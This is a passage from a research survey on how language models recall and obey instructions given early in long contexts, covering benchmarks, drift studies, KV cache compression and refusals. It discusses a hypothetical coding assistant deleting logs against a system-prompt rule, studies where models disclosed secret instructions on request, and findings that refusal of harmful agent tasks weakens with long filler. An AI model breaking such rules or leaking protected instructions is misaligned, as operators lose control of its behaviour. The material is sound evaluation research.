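| RoPE on half of the coordinates | 43.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Fast pairs only | 16.0 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 40.2 | 35.6 | 30.3 | 43.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 |
| RoPE-ID | 39.2 | 29.7 | 14.3 | 44.9 | 37.5 | 22.0 |
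| RoPE-ID with score scaling | 39.2 | 35.6 | 30.8 | 44.9 | 43.4 | 42.0 |

Rotating half of the coordinates and using only fast pairs together let models handle texts four times as long as those in training. Used alone, the first change failed beyond the training length, and the second gave poor results at every length. Score scaling roughly doubled the results at 16,000 tokens, which suggests that dilution remained a problem even when the angles were ones seen in training. RoPE-ID did about as well as YaRN, though YaRN required the text length in advance. On LongBench at 16,000 tokens, RoPE-ID scored higher than YaRN in the smaller model (15.8 vs. 14.1) but lower in the larger one (17.9 vs. 19.6).

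The results support the explanation but don't prove that losing the sink causes the failures, because RoPE-ID also changes how heads match distant keys. The collapse begins beyond the training length, so it shouldn't affect a rule 100,000 tokens back in a model trained thoroughly on 128,000-token texts.

### Copying a rule and following it

If a user asked the coding assistant what the system prompt said about logs, the answer would probably depend on a few dozen retrieval heads. But the assistant could follow the rule against deleting logs, for example by compressing them, without writing any of the rule's words. A head that carried the prohibition to that decision would get a retrieval score of zero, because the score counts only copied tokens.

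Some attention heads influence behaviour in other ways. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, switched off heads in 12 models that had to work out a task from a few examples. Especially in larger models, performance depended mainly on heads that encode which task to perform, and much less on induction heads, which copy earlier text. Many of the task heads had been induction heads earlier in training. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) identified heads that steer a model's overall attention towards relevant text. In Llama 3.2 3B, only five of the top 20 such heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads.

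Working out a task from examples differs from obeying a prohibition. An assistant might therefore quote the rule correctly when asked and still delete the logs, or it might leave the logs alone despite failing to quote the rule. To find the attention heads responsible for obeying the rule, researchers would have to switch heads off while the assistant deals with the full disk, without reminding it of the rule.

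## Recall tests on finished models

Recall tests measure how well a finished model uses distant text, regardless of which heads, rotary pairs or layers it relies on. The simplest is the needle test, which Greg Kamradt introduced in 2023, according to *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*. Many later tests are harder because they require several steps or surround the answer with similar text.

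Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, describe RULER as 13 tasks in four groups: retrieval, tracing through several steps, aggregation and question answering. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes several other tests. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them. BABILong scatters the sentences of a small puzzle through text from books, up to a million tokens long. In GraphWalks, the model has to search a long list of links. In NoLiMa, a 2025 test, the hidden fact shares hardly any words with the question. The table gives an invented example for each kind of test.

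| Kind of test | Hidden in the text | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Simple needle | "The code for the blue door is 4817." | What is the code for the blue door? |
| Variable chain (RULER) | "A = 52", "B = A" and "C = B", far apart | Which variables equal 52? |
| No shared wording (NoLiMa) | "Maria's kitchen looks out on the Eiffel Tower." | Who lives in Paris? |
| Near-identical needles (MRCR) | Eight requests for a poem about rivers, each with a different poem in reply | What was the sixth poem about rivers? |
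| Scattered facts (BABILong) | "John picked up the ball." Much later: "John went to the garden." | Where is the ball? |
| Graph search (GraphWalks) | Hundreds of links such as "A to F" and "F to K" | Which points are two links from A? |

In the simple needle item, words from the question appear right next to the answer, so a retrieval head can find the answer by matching those words. The rule about logs is more like the Paris item, because an error message about a full disk might not mention logs.

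Simple needle tests no longer reveal much about leading models. *TimeStampEval* (2025) cites recall of 27% for Claude 2.1, more than 99% for its successor Claude 3 Opus, and 100% for GPT-4.1 wherever the needle was in a million tokens. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both attribute these results to changes in architecture and training made with such tests in mind, so the scores may overstate how well the models use distant text in general.

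### The dip in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reported the best-known weakness in recall. The researchers gave models 2,655 real Google queries, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. The researchers then changed only the position of the passage with the answer. The table shows accuracy with 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens in total.

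| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower when the answer was in the tenth passage than when it was given no passages. The version with a 16,000-token window scored within 0.3 points of the original wherever the answer was placed, so the longer window did not help.

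The dip also occurs without rotary embeddings. MPT-30B uses ALiBi, which penalises distance, yet it did better with the answer at the start than in the middle. The dip was small in the instruction-trained version in the table, but in the base model, scores at the best and worst positions differed by nearly 10 points. The causal mask could explain the advantage of early text, as the mathematical work on position bias suggests. Consistent with this, Flan-UL2, whose encoder has no causal mask, varied by only 1.9 points on texts within its training length, though it also had a dip on longer texts.

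Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could return the value stored under a given key in a list of random identifiers. With 300 pairs, or about 15,000 tokens, the accuracy of the 16,000-token GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at the worst position. It rose to 100% when the researchers put the key before the list as well as after it. The causal mask prevents list entries from attending to a key that comes later. When the key also comes first, the model can identify the matching entry as it processes the list. Repeating the question made little difference in the Wikipedia test, where the model also had to determine which of several relevant passages answered it.

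### The dip in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the design in October 2026 with 20 documents, five positions and 500 questions in each of four languages. The table shows the percentage-point difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions for models answering without extended reasoning.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
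|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap in 2023 was 22 points. The two tests aren't equally hard, though, because Li and colleagues filled the context with random documents instead of the closest competitors. With 500 questions, a two-point gap could be due to chance. But most of the models did slightly worse in the middle, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce the same pattern in so many of them.

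The gap shrank further when DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues examined cases in which reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In 38% of them, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had missed the most relevant one. Reasoning may also help by restating the relevant passage near the end of the text, closer to where the model writes its answer.

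Results on other tests vary by model. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth, while GPT-5 mini dropped to about 80% at the exact midpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the clearest U-shape. Its accuracy fell to nearly 50% in the middle when it had to draw an inference from the facts. When the models were told not to make things up, GPT-5 mini began to fail in the middle and later parts of texts that filled more than 60% of its window. The architecture was the same under both prompts, so the instruction must have changed how the model searched or how readily it answered.

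Some models have the weakest recall at the start of the input, which would be worse for a system prompt than weak recall in the middle. In tests at up to 128,000 tokens, *HELMET* (2024) found that models generally favoured the most recent text, and that on long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the beginning. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar "Lost at the Start" pattern when open models answered questions about Java and COBOL code, and links it to unfamiliar programming languages.

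### How scores change with length

A single score can hide a steep decline in recall as texts get longer. *GPT-6 Astra güvenlik testinde yüzde 100 yaptı, OpenAI yeni bir eşiği aştı* (Küstür, 2026), an article on a Turkish technology site, reports MRCR results for two OpenAI models. In the version with eight identical requests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on texts of 512,000 to one million. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced on 3 September 2026, scored 100% and 96.3% on the same two ranges.

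A model asked to repeat the sixth poem about rivers has to distinguish it from seven similar poems by order alone. GPT-6 Astra's scores therefore show that at least one model can use order over several hundred thousand tokens, which the theory of rotary embeddings suggests is hard. OpenAI hasn't published the model's position encoding, so the result may not count against the theory. Even a fully rotary model could count the requests as it reads and store "sixth" with the poem, so it wouldn't need to compare distant positions when the question arrives.

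A model that scores high on recall at a million tokens may still fail simple questions about position. Claude Opus 4.6 usually got these wrong, even in the two-line snippets mentioned earlier.

Developers of open models publish fewer such figures. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, checked the main result tables for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. All the tables included coding and agent tasks, but none included the needle test, RULER, BABILong or any of four other families of long-context tests. DeepSeek reported a LongBench v2 score of 51.5, but only for its base model.

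### Tasks surrounded by similar text

Zhang and colleagues then ran their own test, in which the distant text was the problem to be solved. They put a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of the context and filled the rest with similar problems with worked solutions, similar problems without answers, or unrelated news and Wikipedia articles. Each setting had 50 problems. The table shows accuracy when the filler was problems with worked solutions.

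| Model | Middle, 8,000 tokens | Middle, 32,000 | Middle, 64,000 | End, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 2% | 0% | 94% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 84% | 74% | 8% | 96% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 90% | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 80% | 70% | 56% | 90% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 96% | 96% | 94% |

All seven models would have scored 90% or higher on a test that placed the target problem only at the end. MiMo-V2-Flash's accuracy collapsed at 64,000 tokens when the filler was similar problems, but not when it was unrelated. With unrelated filler, the model scored 2 points higher in the middle than at the end, although the distance, rotary angles and windows were the same in both tests. The similar problems, rather than the distance, must therefore have caused most of the loss, probably by competing with the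 target.

The wrong answers support this explanation, since the models had often solved a filler problem instead of the assigned one. Among the five older models in the study, 76% of errors matched the correct answer to a filler problem when the assigned problem was in the middle. When it was at the end, 22% did, which Zhang and colleagues attribute largely to coincidence, since many answers are small whole numbers.

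Filler problems without answers also caused trouble for the newer models.

| Model, 8,000 tokens | End | Middle | Two copies in the middle | One in the middle, one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 98% | 22% | 70% | 98% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 86% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94% | 40% | 92% | 96% |
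| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 84% | 98% |

A second copy of the target problem in the middle hardly shortens the distance to the end, but it raised Kimi k2.5's accuracy from 40% to 92%. The model seems to have had trouble telling which problem mattered, and repetition made the target stand out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss did not grow with distance, measuring 32 points at 8,000 tokens, 16 at 32,000 and 18 at 64,000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that because the filler was unanswered problems, they can't fully separate an effect of position from confusion between similar questions.

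Length alone affected Qwen2.5-7B's recall. With unrelated filler, its accuracy was lower in the middle of the context than at the end, by 4 points at 8,000 tokens and by 30 points at 64,000. Three of the other four older models stayed within 4 points at every length. The fourth, GLM-4.7-FlashX, had a 14-point drop at 64,000 tokens that could be due to chance.

A statement's place in a chain of reasoning can affect recall more than its place in the text. *NeedleChain* (2025) gave models chains of linked statements in mixed order and recorded which ones their answers left out. The omissions were spread fairly evenly over the text, but were much more common for statements in the middle of the chain. Neither rotary angles nor attention windows depend on a statement's place in an argument, so they can't directly explain this pattern.

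These results suggest that the coding assistant would fairly easily find a single rule about logs in 100,000 tokens of unrelated output. It would be more likely to miss the rule if the session also contained other projects' rules about deleting files, some of which allowed deletion.

### What comparisons between models can show

The MiMo models combine sliding-window layers with full attention, but the windows may not explain their results, because Qwen2.5-7B uses full attention in every layer and did worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, three of the four newer models use sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selection of earlier ones, and some of these had almost no loss when the filler was worked solutions. *Needle Threading* (2024) found that most models lost accuracy towards the middle of longer texts, while GPT-4o and Jamba-1.5 Large had perfect scores in the paper's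 single-needle test. Most of Jamba's layers are recurrent, so it can attend directly to distant text in only a few layers.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one design, because the models also differ in size, training data and use of reasoning. Size alone might change the pattern. Liu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 favoured only recent text, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions had the full U-shape, although all three have the same rotary base and training length.

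Comparisons within a single model are more informative. Li and colleagues also moved the correct answer among the four options of multiple-choice questions, which are all close together. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's by 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. A model uses the same encoding and attention layers for every language, so the larger variation must come from its training.

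Researchers disagree about how far training can reduce the dip in long texts. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the dip is inevitable in deep transformers with a causal mask because it exists before training starts. In its experiment, the middle became even weaker relative to the end over the first 100 training steps. But 100 steps are a tiny part of a training run, and the paper leaves open whether training on the right data could close the gap.

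An earlier experiment suggests that training can largely correct a model's poor recall of information in the middle of a long text. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral 7B on artificial questions whose answers depended on short segments of about 128 tokens, placed anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The trained model lost much less information in the middle, although only the training data had changed. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) also cites research that attributes the U-shape, in which recall is better at the start and end of a text than in the middle, largely to the retrieval demands of training. The causal mask may give a model its initial bias, but the size of the dip in a finished model seems to depend heavily on its training.

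Researchers have separated the effects of sliding windows and rotary embeddings only by changing models directly. Kannekanti and colleagues switched off Mistral 7B's window, and Wu and colleagues changed the fast rotary pairs in two other models, though with less conclusive results. Both experiments require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't run them on GPT-6 Astra or other closed models.

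## Tests of whether early instructions are still followed

A model that can find a fact from early in its context may still break a rule stated there. For example, a coding assistant told early on not to delete logs might later delete them because it failed to recall the rule. It might also be able to quote the rule when asked but not apply it when the disk fills up. Or it might follow later text that conflicts with the rule, such as a user's request to free as much space as possible.

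To check recall, a tester can copy the session just before the mistake and ask the copy what the system prompt says about logs. A correct answer doesn't rule out a problem with attention, because the question prompts the model to look for the rule, as in a needle test. To check for a conflict, the tester can delete the competing text and see whether the model then obeys the rule. Most studies run neither check, so they show how often models broke a rule but not why.

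Conflicting instructions can cause many failures by themselves. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) cites a test by Geng and colleagues in which six models received contradictory instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the higher-priority instruction in 20.3% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 47.0%.

### Drift within eight rounds

Instruction drift is a gradual decline in how well a model follows its instructions over a conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy might be told to reply in French and the other to sound very happy. In each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program. They then resumed the original conversation, so the test questions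 could not act as reminders.

In 200 conversations between copies of Llama 2 70B, compliance with early instructions fell significantly within eight rounds. The chatbot also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. At least part of this change therefore came from imitating later text.

Li and colleagues proposed that the system prompt loses influence because it receives less attention as the conversation grows. They tracked one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B in 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the share would have declined smoothly. They acknowledge that this shows only that the loss of attention and the loss of influence occur together. Xiang later found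 that giving the prompt extra attention improved compliance, which is stronger evidence for a causal link.

Sliding windows can't explain this drift, because Llama 2 uses full attention in every layer. In conversations within the model's training length of 4,096 tokens, unfamiliar rotary angles can't explain it either.

### Rules over 50 turns

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) extended such tests to 50 turns in *SEQUOR*. They collected 1,446 rules that real users had given to chatbots, such as avoiding the word "and" or ending every reply with "Thank you for asking". A simulated user states a rule and then asks 50 everyday questions without mentioning the rule again. In other versions, the user gives three rules at once, replaces the rule, adds further rules, or mixes these changes at random. A reply counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force. The table shows how many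 percentage points accuracy fell between the first and last turns.

| Model | One rule | Three rules from the start | Rule replaced every ten turns | Rule added every ten turns, up to three | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 40.0 | 9.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.5 | 16.5 | 9.3 | 40.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 15.0 | 30.5 | 21.5 | 65.5 | 27.0 |
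| Qwen3 4B | 12.5 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 71.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 44.5 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 22.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 59.5 | 41.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 34.5 | 23.5 | 35.5 | 67.5 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.0 | 54.5 | 19.0 | 78.5 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34.0 | 54.0 | 14.5 | 81.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 93.5 | 48.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 65.4 | 27.2 |

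The 11% drop for a single rule in the paper's abstract is close to the result for Gemini, the best model overall, rather than to the average. Another model scored the replies. In a check on answers with known results, it rejected 11.5% of the compliant ones but accepted only 0.7% of the violations. These errors lower every score, but they would produce a decline only if they became more common in later turns.

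Adding rules caused the largest drops, partly because satisfying three rules is harder than satisfying one. But accuracy with three rules was also lower when the user had added them one by one than when the user had given all three at the start. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier rules or combining them with the new ones.

When the user replaced a rule, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, so a long conversation doesn't stop models from following a rule they have just received. Accuracy then fell faster than it had at the start of the conversation. By the last turn, the current rule was only nine turns old, but six of the 11 models had lost at least as much accuracy as they did when a single rule was given 49 turns earlier.

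For those six models, distance from the rule can't be the main explanation. The old rules, and the replies written under them, remain in the context and may interfere with the new rule. Wang and Sun, summarised in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), found this kind of interference in a simpler task. Models read a stream of updates to named values and had to report the latest value for each name. Accuracy fell as outdated values accumulated. In texts of the same length, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two names to less than 5% with 46.

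Some conversations in SEQUOR outgrew the model's context window, and the test removed their oldest turns. The single-rule conversations of gpt-oss-120b averaged 95,000 tokens and varied widely in length, so some of its failures may have occurred after the rule had been removed. Truncation can't explain the drops with random changes, because the user had stated every active rule within the previous 15 turns. It also seems unlikely to explain the Gemma 3 models' failures, because their single-rule conversations averaged about 30,000 tokens.

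The five Gemma 3 and gpt-oss models, which have sliding-window layers, each lost at least 34 points with a single rule, while the other models lost at most 30. With random changes, the two groups overlapped, and Qwen3 4B lost more than Gemma 3 12B. Canaverde and colleagues do not compare architectures, and the five models come from only two families, which also differ from the rest in training.

The timing is also evidence against a simple window effect. At about 600 tokens per turn, the rule would have fallen outside Gemma 3's 1,024-token windows by the third turn. If the main problem were that the windowed layers could no longer access the rule directly, most of the drop in accuracy should appear by then, but average accuracy across the models kept falling as the conversations continued. Windows could still contribute indirectly, for example if the model mainly copies the style of its latest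 replies and small deviations build up.

### Why other tests find little forgetting

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, found almost no forgetting in much noisier conversations. They gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules, such as a project's code name, then added 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or misleading text to every turn. GPT-4o still had all 12 right after 142 turns, when the researchers ran out of time, and DeepSeek had all 12 right after 200. When the user tried to change the code name, GPT-4o pointed out the original one and asked for clarification.

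The task made remembering easier, since nearly every turn required a summary or an answer that depended on the 12 items. GPT-4o often repeated them word for word, so a recent copy was always nearby. Such copies may also have helped DeepSeek. Two hundred turns of about 600 words come to roughly 160,000 tokens, and the researchers assumed, without checking, that DeepSeek's context window was large enough. Even if the original list had dropped out of the window, the model could have taken the facts from its own summaries.

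Models have no such opportunity to rehearse in SEQUOR. They have to apply a style rule while answering questions on other subjects, and a reply that follows the rule usually doesn't state it. The coding assistant is in a similar position if nobody mentions logs for 100,000 tokens.

The same models also failed to follow instructions they had just received. When Ma and Liu asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word essay, it wrote 326 words, and when they asked for at least eight challenges in AI alignment, it listed five. It made these errors even though it could retain facts over 142 turns.

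In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) found that models failed to apply rules even in prompts that were mostly a few hundred tokens long. Mittal combined 90 requests containing formatting rules with additional tasks. When five mathematics problems were added, compliance fell by 17 to 20 points in three models, although the prompt averaged only 393 tokens. Compliance fell most for rules about how to end a reply and hardly at all for bans on certain words or on commas. A ban on deleting logs may be less robust than those bans because it concerns a single decision late in a session.

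In coding sessions, too, the amount of work seems to matter more than the rule's position in its file. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, put a rule in a configuration file that Claude Code reads at the start of a session, requiring it to start every function it wrote with the comment "@tracked". Across 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, McMillan found no detectable effect from moving the rule within the file, lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines, or adding a second file that forbade such comments. The evidence for the absence of an effect was stronger for file length and conflict than for position. All positions were close to the start of the context, so the study doesn't test whether a rule weakens as it becomes more distant during a session.

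The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each function the assistant wrote. At a constant rate, compliance of 95% at the first function would fall to 89% by the sixteenth. The decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis. Compliance also differed by 26 points between two tasks that required similar numbers of functions, so session length alone can't explain the differences in compliance.

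### Removing parts of the system prompt

KV cache compression saves memory by deleting some of the stored keys and values, and system prompts are a natural target because many requests reuse them. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects instruction following in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B first processed a prompt in full. One of five methods then deleted a set share of the prompt's entries, and the model answered using the rest. The 541 prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark in which a program can check whether the model followed each instruction.

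| Method | Entries it keeps | Part of the prompt it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first four and the most recent | Later instructions |
| H2O | Those with the most attention from later tokens, on average | Later instructions |
| SnapKV | Those with the most attention from the last few tokens | Later instructions |
| TOVA | Those with the most attention from the last token | Forcefully worded instructions |
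| K-Norm | Those with the shortest key vectors | Earlier instructions, slightly |

Some instructions failed much sooner than others. Under light StreamingLLM compression, Llama 3 almost always answered in the requested language, but it did so much less often as compression removed more entries. Instructions also began to fail earlier, and at more uneven rates, when a prompt contained several of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rates differ partly because some instructions are harder to follow, and partly because the compression methods delete more of some instructions than of others.

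The next test used a system prompt with two parts. The first part told the model to keep its instructions private and to refuse requests for them, and the second described how to answer. The user asked the model to repeat all previous instructions. As compression increased, the models kept following the second part well but began to disclose it. At very high compression, disclosure fell again because too little of the text remained to repeat. A low disclosure rate can therefore mean either that the secrecy rule works or that the model has lost both the rule and the instructions it was meant to protect.

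The order of the secrecy and task instructions largely explains the result for StreamingLLM. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens on secrecy followed by 100 on the task. If StreamingLLM deletes half of the entries, it keeps the first four tokens and the last 96, which leaves 4% of the secrecy instructions and 96% of the task instructions. When Chen and colleagues put the task first, the models became worse at the task instead of at secrecy. The reversal was not exact, and its size depended on the model and method.

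The researchers tried two repairs that kept the total amount of compression the same. One gave each part an equal share of the cache, and the other protected the key words of the secrecy rule. They scored each repair by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in disclosure, each on a scale of 0 to 100. With StreamingLLM, equal shares raised this score by 22 points for Llama 3 and 18 for Qwen2.5. It rose by 5 points for both models with SnapKV and by at most 2.5 with the other methods, though some of these gains were within the margin of error.

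Deleting equal shares of the two parts doesn't help if a method keeps the wrong tokens. K-Norm deleted the two parts at nearly equal rates but still caused many failures, and protecting the key words improved Qwen2.5's score by 8 points. A secrecy rule that had worked in shorter prompts failed in prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words, where the models disclosed their instructions even with the full cache. Lost cache entries are therefore not the only reason such a rule fails.

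Like a sliding window, StreamingLLM keeps mainly recent tokens, but the experiment differs from testing a model trained with windows in two ways. It deleted entries in every layer, whereas a hybrid model such as Gemma 3 still has full attention in some layers. The two models had also never trained with missing entries, so they had no chance to learn to pass important information forward before it was deleted.

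The surviving entries may have carried some information about the deleted ones, because the models first processed the whole prompt with full attention, which a windowed layer never does. The deleted text was also a few hundred tokens back, and a window leaves nearby text intact. The experiment shows how a model behaves when it loses part of its instructions, but we can't use it to estimate how often Gemma 3 or gpt-oss loses a rule.

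The paper also identifies a cause of broken rules that outsiders could easily mistake for a weakness of the model. If a provider compresses the cache, an assistant could break a rule that the same model would follow with a full cache, even though the rule is still in the prompt. Chen and colleagues compressed only fixed prompts, but they expect similar problems when a system deletes cache entries during a conversation.

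### Repeating instructions near the end

If a rule loses influence because it is far back in the context, repeating it near the end should help. Kutomanov cites a gain of 22.3 percentage points from repeating all requirements at the end of the input, and a return to 90–100% compliance from repeating the instruction. The original studies support the first figure better than the second.

*MMMT-IF* (2024) tests models on up to 20 turns of questions about images. Between questions, the user adds up to six rules about the form of the answers, such as their length or first letter. Averaged over three models, the share of rules followed fell from 81% in the first turn to 64% in the twentieth, and it also fell as the number of rules grew. Repeating all the rules at the end raised the share by 22.3 points on average. The paper concludes that finding the scattered rules is part of the difficulty. But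 the repetition also put the rules in a single list, so the gain doesn't show how much of the problem was distance.

The 90–100% figure comes from Mittal, who did not repeat the instruction but ended the prompt with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above". The table shows compliance for the hardest combination, with five mathematics problems.

| Prompt | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
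|---|---|---|---|
| Original request with its rule | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Original request and five problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Rule under a heading, five problems, reminder | 92.6% | 100% | 98.1% |

The last two rows differ in more than the reminder. The last row puts the rule alone under a heading that calls it important and omits the original request, such as writing an essay. The model therefore has less to do, which could explain some of the improvement. In a separate experiment, Mittal added or removed only the reminder in prompts with one to five rules. The average gain was 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Each setting had only ten prompts, and individual results ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20. The prompts were also too short to show what a reminder would do after 100,000 tokens.

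Repeating the full system prompt has helped in longer conversations. Li and colleagues inserted it again before some of the user's messages in 16-turn conversations. This worked best in the later turns, but it used up much of the context window and lowered scores on general knowledge questions.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared reminders in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and other models rated how strongly the symptoms showed. Repeating the full description of the student reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Each reminder applied to only one reply, and each conversation had only three, on a fixed schedule, so more frequent reminders might have reduced drift further.

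Corrections tailored to the model's recent behaviour reduced drift by 87%. A separate model wrote them by comparing that behaviour with the opening of the conversation. The corrections appeared in the same place as the other reminders, so their advantage must have come from their content. But that content drew on the same rating scale that Leins and colleagues used to measure drift, which may have made the corrections look more effective than they would by another measure. The researchers also cite earlier work in which models described their role consistently when asked but drifted from it in free conversation, so recalling an instruction did not ensure that they kept following it.

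## Tests of refusal and harm detection in long contexts

The rule "never delete logs" exists only in the system prompt. Deleting logs is usually harmless, so an assistant that loses access to the rule has no other reason to keep them. By contrast, developers train models to refuse requests for help with fraud. What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, which are the same at every point in a text, so it can refuse without retrieving a rule from 100,000 tokens back.

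Rotary embeddings and sliding windows could therefore directly prevent a model from using a safety rule written in its context, but they could weaken trained refusal only indirectly. The request itself may be too far back for the model to read reliably, or unfamiliar rotary angles might disrupt the model's processing in general, as happens when attention sinks fail. Training could also be a cause, since a model that learned to refuse mostly in short conversations may refuse less reliably after 100,000 tokens, whatever its architecture.

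### Harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of filler

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured refusals in agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark whose harmful tasks cover eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. The tools were simulated, and each task came with step-by-step instructions so that difficulty would not limit the results. The researchers added filler before or after the task, and another model judged whether the agent had refused. The table shows results with random tokens placed after the task.

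| Model | Listed context window | Refusals of harmful tasks as filler grew | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly, then rose near the limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

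The range for Grok 4 Fast reflects an inconsistency in the paper. The abstract gives its refusal rate with 200,000 tokens of filler as about 10%, but the results section gives it as half the original 80%, or 40%. The paper also reports DeepSeek-V3.1's performance with 200,000 tokens, though the model's listed limit is 128,000. According to an appendix, the researchers stopped at a model's limit when it was below 200,000 and recounted the filler with DeepSeek's own tokenizer, so the model's longest input was probably within its limit.

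Grok 4 Fast refused less often but did not complete more harmful tasks. Its scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, so it seems to have lost the ability to do the tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to a third, but its score on harmless tasks also halved, so more frequent refusals can't fully explain the drop on harmful tasks.

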